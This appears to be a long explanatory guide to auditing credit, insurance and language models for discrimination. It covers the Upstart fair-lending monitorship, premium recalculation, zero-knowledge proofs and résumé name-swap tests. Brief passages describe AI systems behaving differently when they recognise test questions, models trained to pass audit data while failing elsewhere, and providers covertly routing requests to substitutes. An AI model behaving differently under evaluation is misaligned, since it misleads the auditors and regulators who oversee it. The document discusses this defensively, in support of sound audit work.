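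Even two programs that compute Shapley values can give different results. In a credit example in *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP and LIME both showed that being in the youngest age groups raised the prediction and that being in several middle and older age groups lowered it. KernelSHAP showed the same effect for the youngest but almost no effect at most other ages. An auditor investigating age discrimination could reach opposite conclusions about a 50-year-old depending on which program they used.

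High agreement between rankings of a long list of inputs can be misleading. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) calculated SHAP rankings of 47 inputs for six types of model. The correlations between models were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because all six models ignored most of the inputs. The average overlap between their top five inputs was only 0.44, which is about what two lists have when they share three inputs out of five. Some of this disagreement reflected real differences between the models, but reporting only the correlations would have hidden it.

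Retraining the same type of model can also change the ranking. Lin and Wang trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, and the most important input kept its rank, but inputs in the middle of the list moved a great deal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

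Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP is unreliable for proxy audits when inputs are correlated. This is too strong for an auditor with one fixed model, because that model's exact Shapley values don't depend on what another training run would have produced. But it is a good reason not to conclude from SHAP values that a model relies on one of two closely related inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, and not the other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of correlated inputs instead, which seems sensible here.

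Before treating two results as contradictory, an auditor should check that both methods explained the same output, used the same list of inputs, compared the case with the same reference population and filled in missing inputs the same way. If they did, Sarpong and Commey recommend repeating each calculation with more samples to see whether the difference is just approximation error. An auditor can learn much about the methods only from a disagreement that remains after these checks.

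### How well they recover a known answer

Agreement wouldn't prove the methods are right, so some researchers build models for which they can calculate the correct answer. For *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti trained a neural network on about four million artificial cases with three inputs. They defined each input's true importance as the change in output when they lowered that input by one small step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

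This doesn't make the gradient the best method in general, because it measures the effect of a very small change, which is almost exactly how the researchers defined the truth. They set up KernelSHAP and integrated gradients to make a different comparison, between each case and one in which every input was zero. The low scores are still a warning to anyone who reads those two methods' results as the effect of a small change, as people often do.

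Which version works better depends on the question. Chen and colleagues simulated patients whose response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated set. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, the reverse of the result for loans. Spreading credit over correlated genes helped because the researchers wanted to know about the patients rather than the model.

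### Checks before accepting an attribution report

A firm can make explanations misleading, as Günther and colleagues note, so the auditor should compute the attributions rather than accept the firm's own. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. An auditor can adapt much of it, and should be able to answer these questions about any report:

1. *Which output does it explain?* If it explains the logarithm that a GLM adds up, the attributions won't sum to an amount of money.
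2. *Which inputs does it list?* The report should say whether the protected trait is among them. It should also say whether it treats the possible answers to one question as a single input. In the credit study above, LIME's top input was just one of the answers about home ownership.
3. *Who is the customer being compared with?* South gets 30 against the insurer's own customers. It gets 42 against a population with only 30% of people in South, and 0 against other residents of South.
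4. *How did the program fill in missing inputs?* Without this, a reader can't tell whether a zero for group concerns use or information.
5. *Do the numbers add up?* Shapley values should sum to the price minus the reference average. If the program uses random samples, the auditor should run it again with another seed and report how much the values move.
6. *Does it pass a test with a known answer?* The auditor can add a column that the model never receives. The interventional version should give it zero. Scrambling the model's internal parameters should also change the attributions, because otherwise they don't depend on what the model has learned.
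7. *Does an average hide opposite effects?* In the two-district example, the district gets +30 in South and −30 in North, so its average is zero. The report should average absolute values and show results for separate groups of customers. If it uses a small SHAP average to clear an input, it should first shuffle the columns as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend.
8. *What happens when the auditor changes the input?* For every input that the report clears or blames, the auditor should change its value for a range of customers and run the model. If the price moves, the no-effect claim is false, even if the attribution was zero.

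## Removing an input and refitting the model

An auditor can also test an input by removing it. *Deleting* the input means replacing it with a constant, such as its average, without changing the model. *Retraining* means fitting a new model to the same data without the input. The new model can use the remaining inputs in ways the old one didn't.

Suppose the two-district insurer also records postcodes, which match the districts exactly, but its model uses only the district. If an auditor sets the district to its average, every price becomes 150. If the auditor instead drops the district and retrains the model, the postcode takes its place, the prices go back to 180 and 120, and accuracy doesn't change. The accuracy lost after retraining therefore measures how well the other inputs can replace the dropped one, not how much the original model used it.

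The difference also matters when a company removes a forbidden input. A model fitted to both group and district charges group A 100 and group B 200, regardless of district. If the insurer keeps this model and replaces each customer's group value with the average, everyone pays 150, which is the discrimination-free price. If it deletes the group column and retrains, the new model uses district as a proxy for group, which the earlier model didn't do, and customers in South pay 180.

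### Accuracy doesn't make an input legitimate

Companies often defend an input by showing that their model predicts worse without it. In the two districts, each customer's cost is 50 away from the overall average of 150, and each district's average is 30 away from it. Leaving aside luck in individual claims, the district therefore explains

$$\frac{30^2}{50^2} = 36\%$$

of the variation in cost. Refitting with different inputs gives these results:

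| Inputs | Variation in cost explained |
|---|---|
| District | 36% |
| None | 0% |
| Group | 100% |
| Group and district | 100% |

The district adds nothing once the group is known, so all of the model's accuracy came from using the district as a proxy for membership in group B. The insurer could still truthfully say that its model can't predict anything without the district.

An auditor who knows the trait can detect this by refitting the model separately within each group, much as the FTC checked credit scores within racial groups. Including the district wouldn't improve predictions in either group, but in the bad-roads version it would improve them in both.

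### How the Upstart monitorship began

The most detailed public example of refitting by an outsider concerns Upstart, which uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that applicants from colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere, but Upstart disputed this.

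That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a racial justice organization, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay for the work, up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart and the two groups could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final say. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the groups promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination during the agreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and then sue, but they couldn't ask a court to make Upstart comply.

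Upstart had to supply the data and documents needed for the tests, but not its source code or further details of its algorithms. The monitor experimented on a facsimile of the model and planned to check the results by retraining promising alternatives inside Upstart's systems. When the monitor tested for racial proxies, it saw generic labels instead of the inputs' names. The agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results, and the public reports omit each group's approval rate.

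Upstart changed the model before testing began, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title. Upstart began grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the Center's original complaint.

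### Testing for close proxies

The monitor looked for "close" proxies, meaning inputs whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected trait. It first trained simple models to predict the trait from all of Upstart's inputs, then compared their predictions with guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers. The scores below, from Relman Colfax's second report (2021) and third report (2022), combine the share of a group's members that a model identifies with how often the model is right when it places someone in that group. A perfect score is 1.

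| Trait | Guessing | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter. The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks because the labels were BISG estimates, and errors in the labels limit how well any model can predict them. For sex, the monitor didn't specify in the third report how large a gain would have mattered.

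An applicant's age was clearly predictable, partly from the year of their most recent degree. Relman Colfax, the monitor, therefore trained Upstart's model with and without the inputs that best predicted age, separately for borrowers under 62 and those 62 and over. Removing the inputs had a small but statistically significant effect on accuracy in at least one age group, so Relman Colfax concluded that they weren't solely proxies for age.

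That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't rule out inputs that work *largely* as proxies. If South's roads added only 1 to the cost of insuring each customer there, the district would pass this test given enough data, even though 60 of its total effect of 61 came from acting as a proxy. The monitor also removed the suspect inputs together, so one useful input could have made the whole group pass. It acknowledged that the test also doesn't rule out that the model might combine harmless inputs into a proxy internally.

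### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A model without proxies can still have an unlawful disparate impact. Under the traditional test in US lending law, legality depends on whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether another model, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve that need with less harm.

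The monitor investigated further if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Black applicants' approval rate was below 90% of white applicants'. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disadvantage in interest rates, but the gaps were below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. The monitor didn't adjust for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of risk might have a less harmful substitute. It assumed Upstart could show a business need for predicting default and early repayment.

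To find alternatives, the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs. For each combination, it adjusted the model's settings, retrained the model, and measured accuracy and disparities. Retraining is the right choice here because the lender needs to know how well a different model could perform. Deleting inputs from the original model without retraining would usually make the alternatives look less accurate than they could be.

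An alternative model could slightly reduce another group's approval ratio, but it could not create a new significant disparity or significantly worsen an existing one. In a hypothetical example in Relman Colfax's second report, the approval ratio for Black applicants rises from 68% to 88% while the ratio for women falls from 99% to 98%. The monitor could accept that model because the ratio for women stays well above 90%.

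The third report focuses on two alternative models. Both improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 raised the ratio for every group to at least 90%.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

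The points are units of Upstart's confidential error measure, which covers both default and early repayment. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. The monitor also compared how well the models predicted default alone. Model 2 did as well as the existing model, while Model 4 missed more people who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer who repaid.

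Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The firm instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on later versions.

### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on when an alternative is accurate enough. Measured accuracy is uncertain because it depends on which borrowers a model is tested on. Upstart divides its borrowers into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The monitor estimated that, with five parts, the average error had a standard error of 10 points.

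The monitor proposed to accept any alternative whose average error was no more than one standard error above the existing model's, if it also met the other conditions. It argued that Upstart deploys a model knowing that the error could turn out 10 points higher, so the company must consider that level good enough for its business. Model 2 passed and Model 4 didn't.

Upstart called this statistically unsound. In each of at least 15 tests, it runs both models on the same borrowers and measures the difference between them. Suppose a model's errors in five tests are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's are 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The standard error of the first model's average is about 7, and the alternative is only 5 points worse on average, so it passes the monitor's test even though it was worse in all five tests. The errors vary mainly because some groups of borrowers are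 harder to predict, which affects both models equally.

Upstart also argued on commercial grounds that it couldn't accept losses in accuracy that a traditional bank might, because the lenders and investors it depends on are very sensitive to them.

The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. It trained a model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the model on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of the 2019 loans. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because the monitor had used data up to 2021, including the test loans, to choose which inputs to drop, which could have made the alternative look better than it was.

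It was also concerned that a strict rule would leave lenders with almost no alternative models to adopt. Developers optimize the existing model for the chosen accuracy measure, so alternatives usually score at least slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned in its final report (2024) that under such a rule even an elaborate testing programme risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

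Upstart seems to be right about how to measure the difference, and the monitor seems to be right that a measurable difference may not matter. But a standard error is a poor guide to whether the difference matters, because it shrinks as testing increases. The monitor calculated that using 15 test results instead of five would reduce its margin from 10 points to about 5. Model 2, with a difference of 4.8 points, would then have barely passed, although its effect on the business would have been the same.

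A better rule would measure the difference Upstart's way and compare it with a tolerance set before the search, as in equivalence testing. Lenders already make similar judgments. Some don't rebuild a model unless its accuracy falls by more than 5% on newer data, and Upstart typically doesn't replace a model for a gain of less than one point. A lender that ignores a loss of a given size in its ordinary work can hardly call the same loss unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a disparity.

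The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 90% threshold for starting a search and tighter limits on inputs that reveal age. Citing cost, it planned to use a newer search technique only when a group's approval ratio fell below 80%. It also proposed a programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

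### Whether anyone can require the search

Upstart agreed to the search voluntarily. Regulators' power to require one in lending depends largely on disparate-impact law, which has changed since the monitorship ended. From 1977, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognized an "effects test" based on the law's legislative history. In July, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed that test, on the grounds that the Act's text doesn't mention effects.

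The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows them. Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers had sued over the rule on October 29. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

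The CFPB's final rule matters most for loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover, such as unsecured consumer loans, credit cards and car finance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

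States can still act under their own laws. Fourteen attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had disparate-impact rules since late 2025, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A search like the one at Upstart does use estimated race to compare models, although the model it selects never receives race as an input.

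## Confirming that the model tested is the model in use

Every test described so far applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. Suppose the two-district insurer gives its regulator a new model that sets a price of 150 in both districts, while its website still uses the old one and quotes 180 and 120. The regulator could test the new model perfectly and still not learn what customers pay. This can happen without dishonesty, since companies update their models often and the software that issues prices may be separate from the files they send to auditors.

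### Recalculating issued premiums

Insurance regulators check whether insurers charge the premiums their filed rates and rules produce. They do this in market conduct examinations, which review how a company treats its customers. The examiner draws a random sample of policies, recalculates each premium from the filed rates and rules, and counts the mismatches. The insurer issued these policies before the examiner picked them, so it couldn't have known to price them differently.

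The *Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) from North Carolina's insurance department covers two sister companies, Members and Universal. Examiners sampled 100 of 33,279 car policies and found eight wrong premiums. Four used incorrect rates for comprehensive cover, and two used the wrong adjustment for territory. In a sample of 100 home policies, 60 premiums were wrong, mostly because the companies had left one charge out of a calculation.

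The department tolerates error rates below 10% in this area, so it gave the companies only a reminder about the car premiums. But the examiners also told the companies to search their records for the comprehensive-rate error, and the companies found 6,241 affected policies. The sample's 4% error rate would suggest only about 1,300, so the search probably covered more policies or a longer period. A 10% tolerance may be reasonable for scattered clerical mistakes, but it is too generous for a wrong rate table, which affects every customer the table applies to. An auditor should therefore find the cause of each mismatch as well as count them.

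The companies refunded more than $2.6 million in total and paid a $113,000 fine, according to the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Causey fines Members, Universal insurers $113,000 for violations* (2025). Most of the refunds went to home insurance customers who had been paying more than the state's standard rates without being told.

A sample with no mismatches does not rule out a large number of errors. In the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Report of State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (2025), examiners checked the base premiums, territories and other rating details of 100 of the company's 504,848 renewals without surcharges and found no violations. Using the rule of thumb for paired tests, three divided by the sample size, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the renewals, or about 15,000, were wrong.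 A random sample can also miss a short-lived change. If an insurer used the wrong version for one week of the year, a sample of 100 would have about a one in seven chance of missing it.

Recalculation is easy when the filing contains a table of factors. For a model made of hundreds of trees, the examiner needs a working copy. Either way, a perfect match shows only that the insurer uses the model it filed. The two-district insurer would pass, because it charges the filed prices of 180 and 120.

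### When the model changes

An update can bring back an input that earlier versions correctly excluded. Arizona bars insurers from using bankruptcies more than seven years old in the credit scores that set premiums. In the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Report of Market Conduct Examination* (2024), Homesite Insurance Company explained that two of its models had each screened out old bankruptcies, but a programming error removed the screen when the company merged the models. Examiners compared each bankruptcy's date with the policy's start date and confirmed 1,565 violations among 6,816 new policies. Homesite's own data had marked all 6,816 as having no bankruptcy that old. The company refunded $478,022 to customers with new and renewed policies.

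An auditor who had correctly cleared both original models would still have been wrong about the merged one. Even with a simple rate table, the version in use can differ from the one approved. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that two insurers had used the wrong editions of a state's approved base rates and miscalculated a surcharge, and that 2,462 customers had overpaid.

These examinations are retrospective. Arizona published its report three years after the period it covered, and the companies could have changed their models again by then. Testing can also take longer than a version of the model stays in use. Upstart updated its lending model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished its analysis.

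An auditor should keep a copy of the version under test and ask the company to report every change. It also helps to save a few hundred test cases with their outputs and rerun them on the live system after each update. If a deterministic model gives a different answer to any of them, something has changed and the auditor should repeat the full test. Identical answers provide reassurance only about cases like the ones saved. Rerunning saved cases would not have revealed Homesite's error unless at least one of them included an old bankruptcy.

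### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Companies often refuse to give auditors a copy of their model, but cryptography lets an auditor tie the test to one particular model without seeing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using the example of an insurer that decides claims with a secret model.

The insurer first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the model $m$ and a random number $\rho$:

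$$c = \text{Commit}(m;\rho).$$

The commitment is binding, meaning the insurer can't feasibly find a second model that fits the same code. The random number also makes it hiding, meaning nobody can work out the model from the code. Without that number, anyone could find the two-district model by trying every pair of prices until one produced the published code.

A *zero-knowledge proof* then convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A full audit needs two kinds:

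1. *Proof of the audit result.* The insurer proves that the model behind $c$ meets an agreed standard on the auditor's data.
2. *Proof of each decision.* When a customer receives a decision, the insurer proves that the model behind $c$ produced it from that customer's details.

Without the second kind, the insurer could pass the audit with one model and use another for its customers.

To build a proof, software rewrites the model's calculation as equations and commits the company to all the intermediate values. It combines the equations into polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false claim passes one test with probability at most $d/N$, where $N$ is the number of points to choose from. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses about $2^{124}$ points for most of these tests, which makes successful cheating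 extremely unlikely.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, tried this on a mortgage approval model with four inputs. They proved the gap in predicted approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants on 32,768 real applications, in 32 batches. The proved gap was 6.2 percentage points, close to the 6.5 points in the full set of 102,477 applications held back from training. They then trained a second version of the model, and the first version's proof failed when they checked it against the second, as an auditor would want after an unannounced update. However, the software ties each proof to a checking key rather than to a separate commitment to the model, so an auditor still has to confirm that the key belongs to the model in use.

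### What a proof leaves open

A proof guarantees the calculation but not the choice of data. In the design by Uddin and colleagues, the examiner issues a random code that determines which applications enter the test, so the bank can't pick them. But the bank could remove awkward applications from the pool before the code arrives. Uddin and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a step in which banks commit to the whole pool when submitting their regular regulatory filings.

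The data can also be wrong. The gap in the mortgage study was originally 9.1 points. Then a batch failed because of an absurd loan-to-value figure, probably a placeholder code, and limiting extreme values throughout the data reduced the gap to 6.5. Either figure could have had a valid proof, so the auditor has to approve the data cleaning as well as the model.

A company that knows the audit data in advance can tailor its model to them. Luck and colleagues built training data that produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on fresh cases from the same population. The attack didn't break the cryptography, because the company had honestly trained the model it committed to. Luck and colleagues also found that six of nine published audit schemes were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. The remedy is for the auditor to draw fresh test data only after the company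 has committed to its model.

Finally, a proof has the same weaknesses as the test behind it, so proving that a model never receives a trait as an input doesn't rule out that it relies on proxies for that trait.

### What proofs cost

The computation needed for a proof depends heavily on the type of model and on what the company has to prove. *FairZK* (2025) proves a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary figures about the population, without running the model on individual cases. This makes proofs practical for larger models, although someone still has to supply accurate summaries. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on texts used in the audit, while Solberg proves that a model produced a particular reply. The *zkLLMPoT* figure below comes from Xia, Xu and Wang's review in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026)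 and covers only part of the calculation.

| Source | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Approval counts for 1,024 applications | Four inputs | Under 4 seconds |
| *FairZK* | Limit on unfairness | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Score on one 512-token text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| Solberg | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds |

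A token is a word or part of a word. The systems use different hardware and offer different levels of security, so their times are only roughly comparable. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for a small credit model, since all 32 mortgage proofs took about two minutes to produce and under two seconds to check.

Proving that a particular language model produced an output has become much faster. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and called such proofs impractical for production. A year later, Solberg's system took about 0.02 seconds per token for a model more than four times as large, and the proof for the whole sequence cost 6.4 cents. Producing the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

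Solberg's proofs don't hide the model, so they suit models whose weights are already public. They also apply to a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers. On a standard text, that version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. An auditor who tested the original and then accepted proofs about the whole-number version would again have tested the wrong model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights secret and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token.

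Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computation. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This is nearly as fast as ordinary computing, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections.

### Language models behind an interface

Most outsiders reach a commercial language model through an interface (API) that returns only text. Providers often offer dated version names as well as a general name for whichever version is current. An auditor should request the dated version and save its name with every reply. The auditor must still trust the provider to run the version named, and the name may not cover everything that affects the reply. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models can't check which model ran, how precisely it calculated, how much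 reasoning it did, or what hidden prompt it received. A hidden prompt, or *system prompt*, is text that the provider adds before the user's own. Changing it can change how the model treats a customer's race or age, even if the model stays the same.

An auditor can look for changes by sending the same prompts on two dates and comparing the replies. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with simple features of the text, such as the number of words or the share of long words. For each feature, it applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

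$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

If 40% of 500 replies in March are under 100 words, compared with 52% of 500 replies in June, $D$ is at least 0.12. With samples of this size, chance alone produces a $D$ above about 0.086 only 5% of the time, so something has probably changed. The test doesn't show whether the model, the system prompt or a setting changed. It can also miss changes that matter to an auditor, since a model could start treating foreign names differently without changing the length of its replies. Repeating some of the original paired tests, with control pairs, is a more direct check.

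Routing makes changes harder to detect because a provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model. If 10% of the sampled replies come from the substitute, $D$ shrinks to a tenth of its value under full replacement, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many replies to detect the substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for partial substitution by measuring how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. Honest providers also use different settings and default system prompts, so the method first corrects for a general shift in randomness. It then counts the replies that remain unusually surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce. This works better than comparing averages when most replies are genuine, but the auditor needs access to the advertised model's probabilities, which closed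 providers may not give.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize an auditor's test questions and answer them with the advertised model. Because a system may behave differently when it is being tested, unannounced samples of real use are better evidence of what customers receive. A regulator with access to a provider's records could select past requests at random, as insurance examiners select issued policies, and rerun them on the version it tested. It would need the system prompt and settings recorded with each request, and it would have to run each request several times because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt.

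## Testing a language model by editing what it reads

Once auditors know which version of a language model they are testing, they can run paired tests on it, as researchers did with Italian car insurers. But an insurer's form has a box for birthplace, whereas a language model reads free text. In a résumé, for example, a name, college, club or second language can reveal an applicant's race even if the applicant doesn't state it. Nobody can list all the inputs, because any word could affect the answer. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports one that few people would have thought to list, namely which AI model wrote the application.

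The claim that a model never receives an input is therefore almost worthless here. An employer can truthfully say that it never tells the model an applicant's race, but the model can still respond to the applicant's name. The claim that an input has no effect also becomes narrower, because an auditor who changes names and sees no effect has learned little about the effect of colleges or clubs.

### Answers that vary by themselves

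Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model recommends an interview in 60% of runs when a résumé has one name and in 50% when it has another. If the auditor runs each version once, the two answers will differ half the time. But two runs of the first version will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Counting the pairs that differ is therefore almost useless here, though it worked well for insurance quotes, where identical profiles nearly always got the same price.

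The auditor should compare the two rates instead. Detecting a gap between 60% and 50% with 80% probability takes about 390 runs of each version. It's better to spread these runs over many résumés than to use only one, because the effect may differ between résumés. Answers about the same résumé also tend to be similar, so the margin of error should depend mainly on the number of résumés, not the number of runs.

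Many researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that it always picks the most likely next token. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) warns that even this doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Customers may also get a different setting from the one tested. Auditors need control pairs whether or not they set the temperature to zero.

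### Making the edit

1. *Write the base cases.* They should resemble real requests, and the decision should be a close one. If the model rejects everybody, no edit to a name will reveal anything.
2. *Edit one signal.* This could be a name, a stated belief, a sponsor or a sign of distress.
3. *Check the rest of the text.* A program can confirm that the two versions match word for word outside the edit.
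4. *Check that the signal works.* The auditor asks people or models what they infer from each version.
5. *Run the pairs.* The auditor submits each version several times, in separate conversations, along with control pairs. If the model compares two candidates side by side, the auditor should also swap their order, because *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* reports that position matters as well as gender.
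6. *Compare the decisions.* One model can treat groups differently in one kind of output and not in another, so the auditor should test every output that people will use.

Keita and colleagues did these checks more carefully than most. They turned 2,484 public résumés into 12 versions each, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for every version. A program rejected any changes beyond the planned edits. They also asked four models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of 504 versions. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the Black and white versions therefore partly meant comparing résumés that signaled ethnicity clearly with ones that signaled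 it vaguely.

### Separating a name from the words around it

In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, every model gave the male version of a résumé a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. But the versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in names and pronouns. In one example, the woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". The salary gap could have come from the names and pronouns or from the descriptions.

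To separate them, the researchers made four versions of each of 300 résumés by pairing each gender's name, title and pronouns with each gender's descriptive words. The two effects add up to the whole gap. The table shows the results, as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions, when the models played an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
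|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The second experiment supports only the narrower claim that GPT-4o-mini assigns higher pay to people with descriptions like "technical lead". An auditor who had stopped after the main experiment would have reported that it assigns men higher pay. The higher pay for these descriptions could be a proxy effect, or the model could have learned a real difference in what such jobs pay, and editing the résumé can't distinguish the two.

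The effect also depended on the role described in the prompt. When that role was a senior HR expert with fairness training, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only in Llama. The auditor's question can also enlarge an effect. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary on the name only, while still supplying the full résumé, the gap grew in eight of ten combinations of model and role.

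### Realistic context changes the result

A test can also be too simple to find an effect that matters in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the names on 111 real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview the candidates. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple setting like those of earlier studies, the gaps between groups were close to zero, so an auditor would probably have cleared the models.

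Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include. With Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

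An obvious explanation is that Meta's text praises diversity. But the gap stayed about the same after the researchers removed those phrases. Having the commercial models reason step by step before answering eliminated the gap, until the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, which brought it back. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so they substituted the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

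Hiding names wouldn't have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. Open-weight models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that college affiliation may also signal prestige or other things. Their best evidence that race was involved comes from interventions inside the models, covered in the next section.

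An auditor should test the employer's actual prompt, because a clean result from a generic prompt is very weak evidence of how the same model behaves once an employer has added two paragraphs about its values.

### What later models do

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, approved white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and four had no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

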